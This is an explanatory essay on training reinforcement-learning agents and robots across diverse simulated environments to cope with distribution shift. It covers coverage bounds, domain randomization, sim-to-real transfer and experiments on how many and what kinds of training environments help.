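# Diverse Training Populations as a Defense Against Distribution Shift

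## What does it mean to train on a diverse population, and what should it protect against?

Systems that learn from practice tend to do well in situations like the ones they practiced on and often do badly elsewhere. Researchers call any difference between the situations in training and those in deployment a *distribution shift*. One common defense is to make training more varied. Developers train the system with many simulated worlds, opponents or teammates instead of one, and hope that whatever it meets later will resemble something it has already handled. Robotics engineers randomize the physics of their simulators, game researchers keep pools of rival players, and companies train language models on many kinds of task.

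Much of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For example, engineers might want a small wheeled robot to play two-against-two football on an indoor pitch. The robot's controller is the *agent*, and the pitch, the ball and the other players make up its *environment*. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns camera images into commands to the wheels. The agent gets a reward of +1 when its side scores and −1 when the other side does. Each match is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is the agent's *return*. Training adjusts the network to raise the average return.

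A real robot would wear out long before it had played enough matches, so the engineers use a simulator. The simulator needs values for the carpet's friction, the ball's weight and the lights' brightness, and one full set of such values is a *level*. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalises this with a "context", a random seed or list of parameters that determines the level and may change between episodes but never during one. The other three players need policies too, and the easiest source is the agent itself. In *self-play*, copies of the current agent control every player on the pitch.

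So far the engineers have chosen one carpet, one style of opponent and one teammate for the robot's training, but they could vary any of these. The *training population* is the whole set of levels, opponents and partners that the agent meets, together with how often it meets each. The frequencies matter because an opponent who appears in one match out of a million hardly affects what the network learns.

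Kirk and colleagues note that the other players can be treated mathematically as part of the environment, since from the robot's side they are more things that move the ball. In practice, they cause problems that physical conditions such as a slippery carpet do not. An opponent may study the robot for weaknesses. A partner shares the robot's goal but has habits, such as always passing to the left, that a new teammate does not know.

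Even if the robot keeps learning after delivery, it has to play tolerably in its first real match. An agent that keeps changing is also hard to certify, because inspectors would probably have to repeat their checks after every update. Much of the research therefore tests policies *zero-shot*, on something new and with no further training. The simulator will also never match the pitch exactly. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calls some mismatch between training environments and the real world inevitable, at least where engineers have to build the simulator from limited data.

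### Three kinds of deployment

Suppose the engineers vary the friction of the carpet between 0.5 and 1.5 times its usual value during training. After release, the robot might play on a carpet with 1.1 times the usual friction, an exact value it never met in training but could have. It might also play on rubber matting with 2.0 times the usual friction, which is outside the training range. Or a rival team might watch recordings of its matches, discover that it backs away from any player who spins on the spot, and spin deliberately to exploit this.

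One way to test an agent is on new cases from the range it trained on. Procgen, a widely used suite of computer-generated video games, works this way: the agent trains on 200 levels of a game, and the test draws from all the levels the generator can make. Researchers often report the gap between training return and test return. A small gap alone doesn't show that the agent plays well, because an agent that acts at random also has a gap near zero.

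Tests within the limits of training are usually called *interpolation*, and tests beyond them, such as the one on rubber matting, are called *extrapolation*. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single test can mix the two, as when the friction is familiar but the ball is heavier than any in training. Jeen trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, then tested them at 1.0, which lies between the training values, and at 2.0, which lies beyond them. The agents had never encountered 1.0 in training either, so a test can fall within the training limits without coming from the training distribution.

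The spinning rivals differ because somebody chose that situation for its effect on this particular robot. An ordinary test will usually miss the resulting failure, even though the rival team can cause it in every match. If such an opponent turns up by chance in one match out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random matches has about a 90% chance of never including one.

Good results in one kind of deployment are therefore poor evidence about another, and experiments support this. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Classifiers that were robust to artificial disturbances (added noise, simulated weather, images altered on purpose to cause errors) were often little or no more robust to natural differences between photo collections. Training on larger and more diverse data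 was the main thing that helped, but most of the accuracy loss remained. Go programs can also perform much worse against hostile opponents than against ordinary ones. Their average play is far above any human's, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) starts from the finding that opponents built to exploit them could still beat them, and it treats good worst-case performance as an unsolved problem.

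### The argument from coverage

The basic argument for diversity takes two lines of algebra. Let x stand for a complete situation: a level, the opponents and the partner. Write p(x) for the share of training matches in which x occurs and q(x) for its share in deployment. Let L(x) be the policy's loss in that situation, any measure of failure that is never negative, such as the chance of losing the match. Now suppose that no situation is more than c times as frequent in deployment as in training, so that q(x) ≤ c · p(x) for every x. Then:

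average loss in deployment = Σ q(x) · L(x)

≤ Σ c · p(x) · L(x) = c × average loss in training

The step from the first line to the second multiplies each inequality by L(x), which is valid only because L(x) is never negative. The argument also assumes that the same situation produces the same loss in both places. If x leaves out something that matters, such as a draught that pushes the ball, the two losses can differ and the bound fails.

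In *Compositionality in Time Series*, a paper on forecasting the condition of intensive-care patients, Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler (2025) proved that the frequency ratio stays below C everywhere if and only if every predictor under consideration has a deployment loss of at most C times its training loss. A better guarantee requires knowing more about the particular policy or about the world.

If the robot loses 1% of its training matches and c is 50, the bound allows it to lose up to 50% of its real matches. This would happen if all the defeats came from one style of opponent, which makes up 1% of training, and the robot entered a league where half the teams play that style. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes the general case: the worst average loss over all deployments with a ratio of at most 1/α equals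 the average loss on the worst α share of training. With c = 50, that share is the worst 2%, and if half of it consists of certain defeats and half of certain wins, the robot loses exactly 50% of its matches. With c = 100, the share shrinks to the worst 1%, which could all be defeats, so the robot could lose every match.

If a situation is absent from training, p(x) is zero and no value of c is large enough. The robot may fail there every time, however well it does elsewhere. If such situations make up a share u of deployment, we can guarantee only that the overall failure rate is at most u plus c times the training failure rate, with c calculated only over situations that appear in training.

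The value of c differs across the three kinds of deployment. New draws from the training distribution have c = 1, so the only concern is whether training sampled enough levels to represent the distribution. Situations outside the training range have no finite c. An attacker who presents the same situation x in every match raises q(x) to 1, so c = 1/p(x), which is a million if x came up once in a million training matches. Random variety helps little against such an attacker unless failures are already rarer than one in a million.

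*Coverage* means how much of what a system meets in deployment is also present, with enough weight, in the training population. Widening the population improves coverage but leaves less weight for the conditions already included, because the frequencies have to add up to one. If a robot's training friction is spread evenly over a range, and its future owner's carpets occupy a tenth of that range, c is 10. If the engineers double the range, the same carpets occupy a twentieth of it and c rises to 20, but carpets in the added part of the range now have a bound where they previously had none. Domain randomization, which trains on simulator settings drawn at random from a wide, fixed range, involves the same tradeoff. A policy that has to cope with the whole range may also do worse on average in training, which loosens the bound further.

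More practice can make up for thin coverage to some extent, but not where p(x) is zero. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain adaptation*, asked whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. By the bound alone, an owner who wants at most 1% defeats at c = 50 needs a training failure rate of at most 0.02%.

### What the bound leaves out

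The bound treats every situation as separate, but a neural network trained at a friction of 1.4 may also perform well at 1.6. Whether it does depends on the structure of the environment. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) say that generalizing from a few contexts is impossible without structure or prior information, and they analyze one kind of structure. They assume that the physics and rewards change smoothly with a parameter such as friction, and that the agent can observe the rate of change. The agent can then use a single training level to estimate the future reward to expect at nearby settings, with an error that grows at most with the square of the distance from that level. The result does not cover settings where the physics changes abruptly, for instance where the wheels begin to skid.

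A policy can also have low training loss for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on two sets of demonstrations. One paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When given instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. It had learned to rely on the viewpoint and ignore the instruction, a rule that fits every training case. Only the pairing was new, so a check of each factor separately would have found nothing missing from the training data.

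Xing and colleagues trace the problem to the way developers build large robot datasets, which is by combining separate collections that each vary little and hardly overlap. For two equally large collections with nothing in common, they derive that the irrelevant factor (the viewpoint) predicts the relevant one (the instruction) with a strength of 4/(D + 4), on a scale from 0 to 1. D is the variety of both factors within each collection, in bits, summed over the two collections. With one viewpoint and one instruction in each collection, D is 0 and the prediction is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions in each, D is 8 and the strength falls to a third. Overlap between the collections weakens the link further. By this account, adding a thousand new environments may do little good if each comes with its own task.

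### Average return and the worst case

Ordinary training maximizes average return over the population, so a policy can fail in rare situations and still score well. For example, one football robot might win 99% of its training matches but always lose to the 1% of teams that play a certain style, while another wins 90% of its matches against every style. The first has the higher average return. But if opponents can choose how to play, they can all use the style that beats the first robot, and it will lose every match while the second still wins 90%.

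A worst-case objective chooses the policy with the highest minimum return across all allowed situations. Duchi and Namkoong study intermediate objectives, which guard against every deployment within some distance of the training distribution. In one simulation, the target followed a different rule in about 5% of cases, and a model trained to minimize average error predicted those cases badly and the rest well. Stronger protection reduced the large errors but slightly raised the average error. How much average performance to give up depends on the expected deployment, and for shifts milder than the worst case, the robust method is not guaranteed to do better than ordinary training.

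The same choice comes up in testing. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared five agents under 432 configurations of one learned attack and warns that an agent with a good average return can still fail catastrophically against some of them. It recommends reporting the lowest return, or the average return against the worst few percent of attackers, but acknowledges that the lowest return alone is too strict a standard when less is at stake. The settings that made the attack strongest against one agent did not carry over to the others, so a fair test has to tune the attack separately for each agent. Worst-case training has the further problem that no policy can do well in some levels. A pitch too slippery to drive on gives the lowest return whatever the policy does, so some methods use *regret* instead, which is the gap between the best possible return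 in a level and the return the policy gets there.

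## Does randomizing a simulator prepare a robot for the real world?

Some of the values that engineers give a simulator will be wrong, and roboticists call the resulting mismatch with the real world the *reality gap*. To cope with it, engineers can use domain randomization, which means training a policy on thousands of simulators, each wrong in a different way, instead of trying to build one correct simulator. They hope that a policy that works in all of them will also work in reality.

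For the football robot, the engineers would first choose which parameters to vary. Some affect what the camera sees, such as textures, lights and the camera's own position. Others affect how things move, such as the robot's mass, the carpet's friction and the delay between a command and the motor's response. The engineers then set a range for each parameter, for instance a delay of 0 to 20 milliseconds. At the start of every match, the training program draws one value from each range and keeps the resulting level fixed until the match ends. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return over all the levels drawn. If ξ stands for the list of parameter values, p(ξ) for the distribution they come from, and J(θ, ξ) for the expected return in level ξ of a policy with network weights θ, training looks for the θ that maximizes

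J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

Several of these choices rest on habit or convenience. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note that drawing new values once per episode is the most common approach but has no rigorous justification. Drawing new values at every time step causes other problems. For example, if the simulator keeps changing the size of stacked blocks, the blocks lose contact or overlap, and the stack moves for no physical reason. Muratore and colleagues also advise starting with a few important parameters, because the computation needed to estimate the average return grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

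### From random textures to robot hands

According to Muratore and colleagues, Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors in 1995 and achieved what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Later methods vary the simulator's own parameters. In 2016 Sadeghi and Levine trained a small drone to avoid collisions in simulated hallways with varied textures, and it then flew in real ones. But avoiding a wall takes little precision, so it remained unclear whether the method would work for tasks that need more.

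Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on the task of locating an object on a table from a single camera image. They trained one network for each of eight simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube, on simulated images that made no attempt at realism. Every surface got a random flat color, gradient or checker pattern. The program also varied the lights, image noise and camera position, and added up to ten irrelevant objects to the table. The researchers then tested the networks on 480 webcam images of a real table, with tape and wires on the floor and no control over the lighting. The networks located the objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, although they had not been trained on any real images of the task, and the researchers used them to guide a robot's grasps in clutter. The error on simulated images was only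 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomization did not fully close the gap between simulation and reality.

Tobin and colleagues suggested that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like one more variation. Realism can still help. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) trained networks on images of eight quality levels, with 30,000 images per level, and tested them on real photographs. From the crudest level to the best, the average sideways error fell from 4.37 cm to 0.53 cm and the orientation error from 13 degrees to 3. Adding only directional lights to the crudest images removed about two thirds of the error. The researchers knew the colors of the object and its background in advance, which probably made realism more useful than it would be in an unknown room. In a second experiment, with unfamiliar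 backgrounds and clutter, random textures and random distracting objects both mattered.

Researchers also randomized physics. Tobin and colleagues cite an earlier robot that learned to pivot a tool in its gripper under random friction and delays. In 2018 Peng and colleagues varied the simulated dynamics of a robot arm and trained it to push objects to a chosen place. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) lists their work among the main early examples. Also in 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn an object in its fingers. OpenAI drew friction and joint damping uniformly from continuous ranges and randomly changed the object's appearance. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next.

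A year later OpenAI introduced Automatic Domain Randomization in a project where the hand manipulated a Rubik's cube. Each parameter's range starts narrow, and the program widens it when the policy succeeds at its edge, so training gets harder as the policy improves. The engineers don't have to guess how much variation the policy can handle. But the program can widen the ranges only of parameters the engineers listed, and it widens them based on success in simulation, which may have little to do with how the real hand differs from the simulated one.

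### Why a policy can succeed in a world it cannot identify in advance

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when the policy with the best average return in simulation is also close to the best possible policy in reality. They model the simulator as a set of Markov decision processes, one for each choice of parameters. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards. One of these processes represents the real world, but the engineers don't know which. The *sim-to-real gap* of a policy is its regret in the real world.

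Suppose the set contains M worlds and training draws each equally often. The proof starts from any policy whose gap is at most C in every world. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C. The coverage bound from the previous section, with c = M, then limits its real-world gap to M × C.

It remains to show that some policy has a small C. Chen and colleagues construct policies that learn during the episode. They try actions, compare the results with what each candidate world would produce, and act on what they find. For an episode of H steps, this gives

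Gap ≤ constant × D × √(M³ · H · log(MH)),

where D measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The total loss grows only slightly faster than the square root of H, so in an episode four times as long, the bound on the loss per step is roughly half as large. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the policy can find out quickly where it is, and the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of H. Some loss is unavoidable in general. The researchers also prove that for some sets of worlds every policy has a gap of at least the order of √(DMH).

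These results depend on memory. Suppose that on each of 100 turns a ball appears at random to the robot's left or right, and the robot earns a point for turning toward it. In half the levels, the steering is reversed. A policy that sees only the ball's current position cannot tell which kind of level it is in, so it averages 50 points across the two kinds whatever rule it follows. A policy with memory can give one command, observe which way the robot turns, and steer correctly from then on. It loses one point in half the levels and none in the others, for an average of 99.5. Training on both kinds of level rewards a policy with memory for learning to run this test.

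The theory makes some demanding assumptions. The real world has to be in the set. In the version for infinitely many worlds, training instead has to put some probability on worlds close to the real one. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. This rules out irreversible accidents, such as a robot wrecking itself by driving into a wall at full speed to test the friction. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the best policy on average, which neural network training doesn't guarantee.

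For continuous ranges, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that training draws a world near the real one. Wider ranges therefore weaken the bound, as they did for the carpets, and the effect multiplies across parameters. If the real values already lie within the ranges, doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters divides that probability by 1,024. But the bound is a worst case, and actual policies may lose much less.

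### Simulators that are all wrong in the same direction

Simulators that closely match the real world do not guarantee that a policy will respect a strict limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that maximize reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. It constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy from domain randomization still breaks the limit.

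The robot starts at a fork and chooses between two actions. Either one takes it to a busy area or an empty area, where it stays forever. In the busy area it earns one point of reward and one point of cost at every step, and in the empty area it gets neither. Let ε be a small error, here 0.01. The probabilities of ending up in the busy area are:

| | In every simulator | In the real world |
|---|---|---|
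| Action 1 | 51% | 52% |
| Action 2 | 50% | 51% |

Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A robot in the busy area then builds up a total cost of 9, so the expected cost of an action is 9 times its probability in the table. The budget is 9 × 0.51 = 4.59. In simulation, action 1 has an expected cost of 4.59 and earns more reward than action 2, so training selects it. In reality, its expected cost is 4.68, which exceeds the budget, while action 2 would have stayed within it at 4.59.

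Drawing more simulators doesn't help in this example, because they all have the same error. The overrun is about 2% of the budget and shrinks as ε does. It would hardly matter for a robot that may occasionally brush against a cushion, but it is a problem for anyone who needs a guarantee that the real robot stays within its limit.

The violations were larger on real machines. As and colleagues tested a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization satisfied the safety constraint in simulation but clearly violated it on both machines. Their own method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost during training. At each step, several simulators with different parameters predict the next state, and the penalty grows with the variance of their predictions. This teaches the policy to avoid situations where the outcome depends heavily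 on parameters nobody knows exactly. SPiDR's policies met the constraint on both machines. The car also did better at its task with SPiDR, because policies from ordinary randomization often overshot the target and SPiDR's more cautious ones did not.

The method is provably safe if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch. Engineers cannot measure that mismatch without data from the real system, so the method uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, their predictions may agree and still be wrong. However, SPiDR met the constraint in a simulated racing test where the training simulator lacked effects present in the test simulator, so the penalty can provide some margin even then.

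### Effects that no parameter represents

Randomization can vary only what a simulator's equations describe. Tobin and colleagues wrote that the simulators of the time did not capture bending parts, play between gears, wear or the motion of fluids. Varying mass and friction cannot reproduce play between gears, although a policy trained under random delays might cope with it anyway. When a simulator leaves out such an effect, the real world is outside the set of simulators that Chen and colleagues consider, so their bound does not apply.

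Simulators also differ from each other in ways that no listed parameter controls. Muratore and colleagues reported notable differences when they moved a policy from one physics engine to another and back. The engines differ in how they handle friction and contact, which matter most when a robot grasps or pushes something. Moving a policy between engines is therefore an easy preliminary test, but passing it is weak evidence about effects that both engines omit.

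Another option is to let the robot stop. In *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations and halts when other policies that fit the same demonstrations would act differently. The guarantee holds however much the dynamics change, but the method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment. It also assumes that stopping is safe, which would not be true for a drone in the air.

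### A robot that walked without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) questioned whether randomization was responsible for the successes credited to it. They trained trotting and pacing policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a single simulator with fixed physics, and the real robot walked with these policies on the first attempt. Earlier researchers had also used simulation to train policies for the same robot model and kinds of gait, but those policies failed on the real robot until the researchers added an adaptation step.

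They then increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay upright for ten seconds. The table shows the largest disturbance the policies withstood. The simulated values are averages over three policies, and the real ones come from a single policy for each gait.

| Disturbance | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
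| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The policies tolerated larger errors than they were likely to meet. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the delay on the real robot is usually under 4 ms. However, some of the policies were less robust on the real robot than in simulation, especially for pacing and on uphill slopes. Staying upright is also a lenient test, since a robot can pass it without walking at the commanded speed.

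Xie and colleagues traced the earlier failure to two design choices. The earlier policies did not receive the body's velocity as an input, and their motors pulled the joints toward the target angles much more stiffly. When the researchers restored these choices, randomizing the dynamics was not enough to make the policies work on the real robot. They conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. The study shows that a successful transfer from a randomized simulator is poor evidence for randomization unless somebody also tried the same controller without it. Randomization could still be useful in other cases, since the study covers only one robot and fairly gentle gaits, and Xie and colleagues expect that results may differ for galloping or jumping.

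The study also found that randomizing parameters that were not causing trouble could make the policies overcautious and add little robustness. In the football example, if the range of friction includes carpets as slippery as ice, a policy without memory has to choose one speed for all of them, and falls on the slippery carpets may lose more reward than fast play on ordinary carpet gains. In that case, the robot moves slowly on every pitch. A policy with memory could speed up once it had felt the grip, but it would first have to learn how. Where a parameter was causing a problem, Xie and colleagues found that randomizing it closed the gap. They recommend first testing the policy in altered simulators to find which parameters matter, then randomizing only those.

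### Training on what went wrong

If engineers can wait for the robot to fail, they can build the training population around the failure. Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fail2Progress* with robots that plan a sequence of actions such as picking, placing and pushing. The robot uses a learned model to predict how each action will change the relations between objects, for instance whether a capsule will still be inside a cup. The researchers first trained the model on 40,000 simulated actions. In one task, the robot had to put capsules into cups and arrange the cups on another table. It failed because the model had not learned that a capsule moves with its cup.

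After a failure, the robot records what it saw and which action it took. The program then generates 20 simulated scenes in which the objects stand in the same relations as before the failure, varying the scenes so that they aren't all alike. For each scene, it looks for an action whose result the model predicts with low confidence, simulates that action and trains the model further on the outcome.

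The best version of the model completed 86% of its simulated trials after this extra training, compared with 11% before it. Another 2,000 examples without this targeting raised the figure only to 16%. Domain randomization, which kept the action from the failure but randomized the objects and their surroundings, raised it to 48%. The targeted training's lead over domain randomization grew as scenes got harder, from 90% versus 59% with three objects to 82% versus 36% with seven.

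This fits the argument from coverage, since twenty well-chosen scenes give the relevant situations more weight than thousands of scenes that mostly leave them out. However, variety also helped a good deal. The randomized data in this comparison, which was already built around the failed action, raised the success rate from 11% to 48%. The experiment provides little evidence about errors in a simulator's physics. Huang and colleagues sort failures into wrong predictions by the model and mismatches between simulation and reality, and their method repairs only the first kind. On the real robot it succeeded about 80% of the time, in ten trials for each number of objects, and its performance dropped when the researchers added noise to the sensor data. The method also needs a failure to start from, which is less acceptable when the failure is a crash than when it is a misplaced cup.

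### Racing on unseen tracks

A crash at racing speed often destroys a drone, so a racing drone has to fly a new track correctly the first time. Policies trained on one track are very bad at this. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that had mastered one course by adding a gate directly on its usual path. The drone passed through the new gate and then crashed. The policy had apparently memorized a sequence of movements rather than learning to fly through gates in general.

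Their remedy was to vary the layout of the track. The policy trains on 96 simulated tracks at once, and when its return on one of them stops changing, the program tends to replace that track with a new one. To make a track, the program draws random points in space, fits a smooth closed curve to them and places gates along it, so there is always a smooth path through all the gates. The researchers tested the policy on 40 new tracks, with 25 simulated attempts at each. It completed a lap without crashing in 69.8% of attempts. The best earlier method did so in 2.4%, and policies trained on a single track never did. On a real drone, the new policy completed all four tracks the researchers tried, with lap times on average 6.6% longer than in simulation. It was about 15% slower than policies trained specifically for each track.

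How the program varied the tracks mattered. When the researchers placed gates uniformly at random, the score, which combines success and speed, fell by half. Many random layouts are impossible to fly or useless for training the policy, so they take up time without covering more of the tracks people actually build.

Adding memory lowered the score by 13%. This does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, because the two cases differ. Gate positions varied between tracks, but the policy received the positions of the next two gates as input, so it had little left to work out from experience. Memory should help more when the varying factor is hidden, such as friction or faulty wiring.

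The result is strong evidence about new tracks similar to those used in training. Of the 40 test tracks, 31 came from the same generator as the training tracks, and people designed the other nine. Green and colleagues have not established how well the policy performs on very different types of track, or with moving gates or new obstacles. The real flights also relied on an external motion-capture system to locate the drone. A version that used camera images completed 60.8% of its attempts in simulation.

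### Measuring the robot as well

Engineers usually both measure the real system and randomize the simulated one. According to Chen and colleagues, they typically build a simulator close to the real system, calibrate it against measurements, and then randomize around the calibrated values, so that the ranges are likely to include the true values. Even Tobin and colleagues, who used unrealistic textures, placed the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood and varied its position by only a few centimeters.

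Measurement can also set the width of the ranges. Muratore and colleagues explain that experiments on the robot yield an estimate of each parameter and of the error in that estimate, which together define a distribution to draw from. If engineers weigh the football robot and know its mass to within 2%, they gain little by training on robots half as heavy. They can save the wide ranges for quantities they cannot measure, such as the friction of a customer's carpet. Readings from the real sensors can likewise help engineers choose how much noise to simulate. Noise much weaker than the real sensors' errors makes the randomization pointless, and noise that is too strong prevents the policy from learning.

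In some methods, engineers repeatedly train a policy, run it on the real robot, compare its behavior with the simulation, and shift the distribution of parameters until the two match more closely. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* describes one such method from 2019. The real runs show which settings resemble this particular robot, information that Automatic Domain Randomization lacks. They also take time and risk damaging the hardware, and a distribution fitted closely to one robot may suit another less well, or the same one after a year of wear. Adjusting the parameters also cannot add an effect that the simulator leaves out. If the simulation and the robot still differ after the best adjustment, the engineers have to change the simulator itself or let the policy learn on the robot.

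## How do the number and kind of training environments affect performance in new ones?

A drone policy trained on one track crashed on new ones, while a policy trained on a changing set of tracks usually completed them. This comparison doesn't show how many training environments a system needs or how they should differ. The usual measure of generalization is the *generalization gap*, which is training return minus test return. If the football robot outscores its opponents by 0.6 goals per match on the carpets it trained on and by 0.2 on new ones, its gap is 0.4.

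Much of the early work used games, because a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Each agent trained on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. In 2020 the same group repeated the experiment with the sixteen games of Procgen, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

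Every agent in a comparison played for the same number of steps, so the differences in performance come from the number of levels, not the amount of training. An agent with 10,000 levels practices each one a hundredth as often as an agent with 100, yet it does better on new levels. However, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the experiments show how many levels an agent needs before it stops memorizing them, but not how it would handle something in deployment that the generator would never make. McKee and colleagues later ran similar experiments in multiplayer games.

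### Variety in agents that keep learning

A count of levels doesn't distinguish between kinds of variety. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a grid world called Banyan to study these kinds separately. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid, picking up colored shapes and placing them next to each other. Certain pairs merge into a new shape. Each task has a goal object, and the agent has to discover the recipe for it. If a wrong merge uses up an object the recipe needs, the episode ends with a penalty.

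The tasks can vary in the layout of the walls, the objects that a recipe uses, and the recipe's structure, meaning which steps depend on which. In the first experiment, agents trained on one set of tasks for 100 million steps and then on a set of new tasks for another 100 million. The first set contained between 1 and 10,000 layouts or choices of objects, or between 1 and 256 recipe structures. More variety of any kind in the first set reduced the drop in success at the switch, and agents trained first on the most varied sets started the new tasks close to the level they had reached on the old ones.

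Only variety in structure also improved the agents' performance on the first set after they had trained on the second. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can reuse the order of steps it learned for one recipe when the walls or objects change, but needs a different order for a recipe with a different structure. Training on a few dozen structures may therefore teach an agent more about making things than training on ten thousand layouts.

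The researchers then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row, each with n recipes and n layouts, for 100 million steps per set. With n = 16, success at the end of a set rose from about 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth. With n = 256, it rose only from 79% on the third set to 81% on the tenth. Success on the final set was highest with n = 16 and fell with each doubling, to 89% at n = 32, 87% at 64, 83% at 128 and 81% at 256.

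One possible explanation is that the agents with 256 recipes got a sixteenth as much practice on each recipe, because they had the same number of steps for sixteen times as many recipes. But this cannot fully explain the result, because they did better on the first set than the agents with 16 recipes, at 77% against 69%. The agents with 256 recipes also kept improving on the first set after they stopped training on it. By the end of the sequence they succeeded on 93% of those tasks, compared with 81% of the tasks they had just practiced.

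Seth and colleagues conclude that the agents went on learning what all the sets had in common but stopped learning what was particular to each new one, even though there was plenty to learn because no merge of objects recurred from one set to the next. The researchers suspect a form of *primacy bias*, in which the features a network learns first shape everything it learns later, but they did not test this. The plateau remained with larger networks, with a transformer in place of the recurrent network, and with three methods designed for continual learning. It also appeared in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator with much less tidy tasks. All of these environments are toy worlds. The researchers also changed only one component at a time, so a combination of remedies might still work.

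The plateau applies to agents that keep training after the shift. For a policy whose weights stay fixed after delivery, the initial drop in performance at the shift matters more, and the most varied training did best on that measure. The football robot's makers would want many training environments if it had to play well in its first match in a new hall, but a moderate number might serve them better if it had weeks to train in each new hall.

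### Robots that pick up unfamiliar objects

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on π0.5, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Before further training, π0.5 could lift the requested object about 30% of the time in simulated household scenes. The researchers trained it further on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. The 16 tasks used four objects in four scenes each, and the 144 used twelve objects in twelve scenes. They then tested it on the training objects in new scenes and on six objects absent from every training set.

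Training on a single task made the robot worse at lifting unfamiliar objects. Training on more tasks made it better, by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects. The best results came from methods with a *critic*, a second network that estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. The simplest method, which only imitates the robot's own successful attempts, improved performance much less and made the robot worse at lifting some of the new objects.

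The robot practiced each task 20 times per round, so more tasks also meant more data. One task over ten rounds came to 200 attempts, and 144 tasks over fifteen rounds came to 43,200. The main result therefore can't show whether variety or volume improved performance. In a separate test on another set of tasks, collecting more attempts per task brought diminishing gains, which suggests that volume alone would have had a limited effect.

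A smaller comparison in the same study keeps the amount of training data equal. One version of the robot trained on one object in eight scenes, and another on eight objects in one scene each. Training on varied scenes did better in new scenes, by 6.6 points, and training on varied objects did better with new objects, by 9.4 points. But with the best method, training on eight objects beat the original model on both tests, while training on as many as sixteen scenes hardly beat it on new objects. This may be because a new scene mostly changes what the camera sees, while a new object may need a different grip.

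Success also tended to improve most with new objects that resembled something in training. When the critic only chose among movements that the original model proposed, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% as the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks. The larger set added soap dispensers and salt shakers, which have a similar shape. Training therefore seems to need to cover the kind of grip that a new object requires. Korniak and colleagues also tried LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks have little in common, and found that training on up to 64 tasks brought no improvement on unseen ones. All of the experiments were in simulation.

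### What an environment is for a language model

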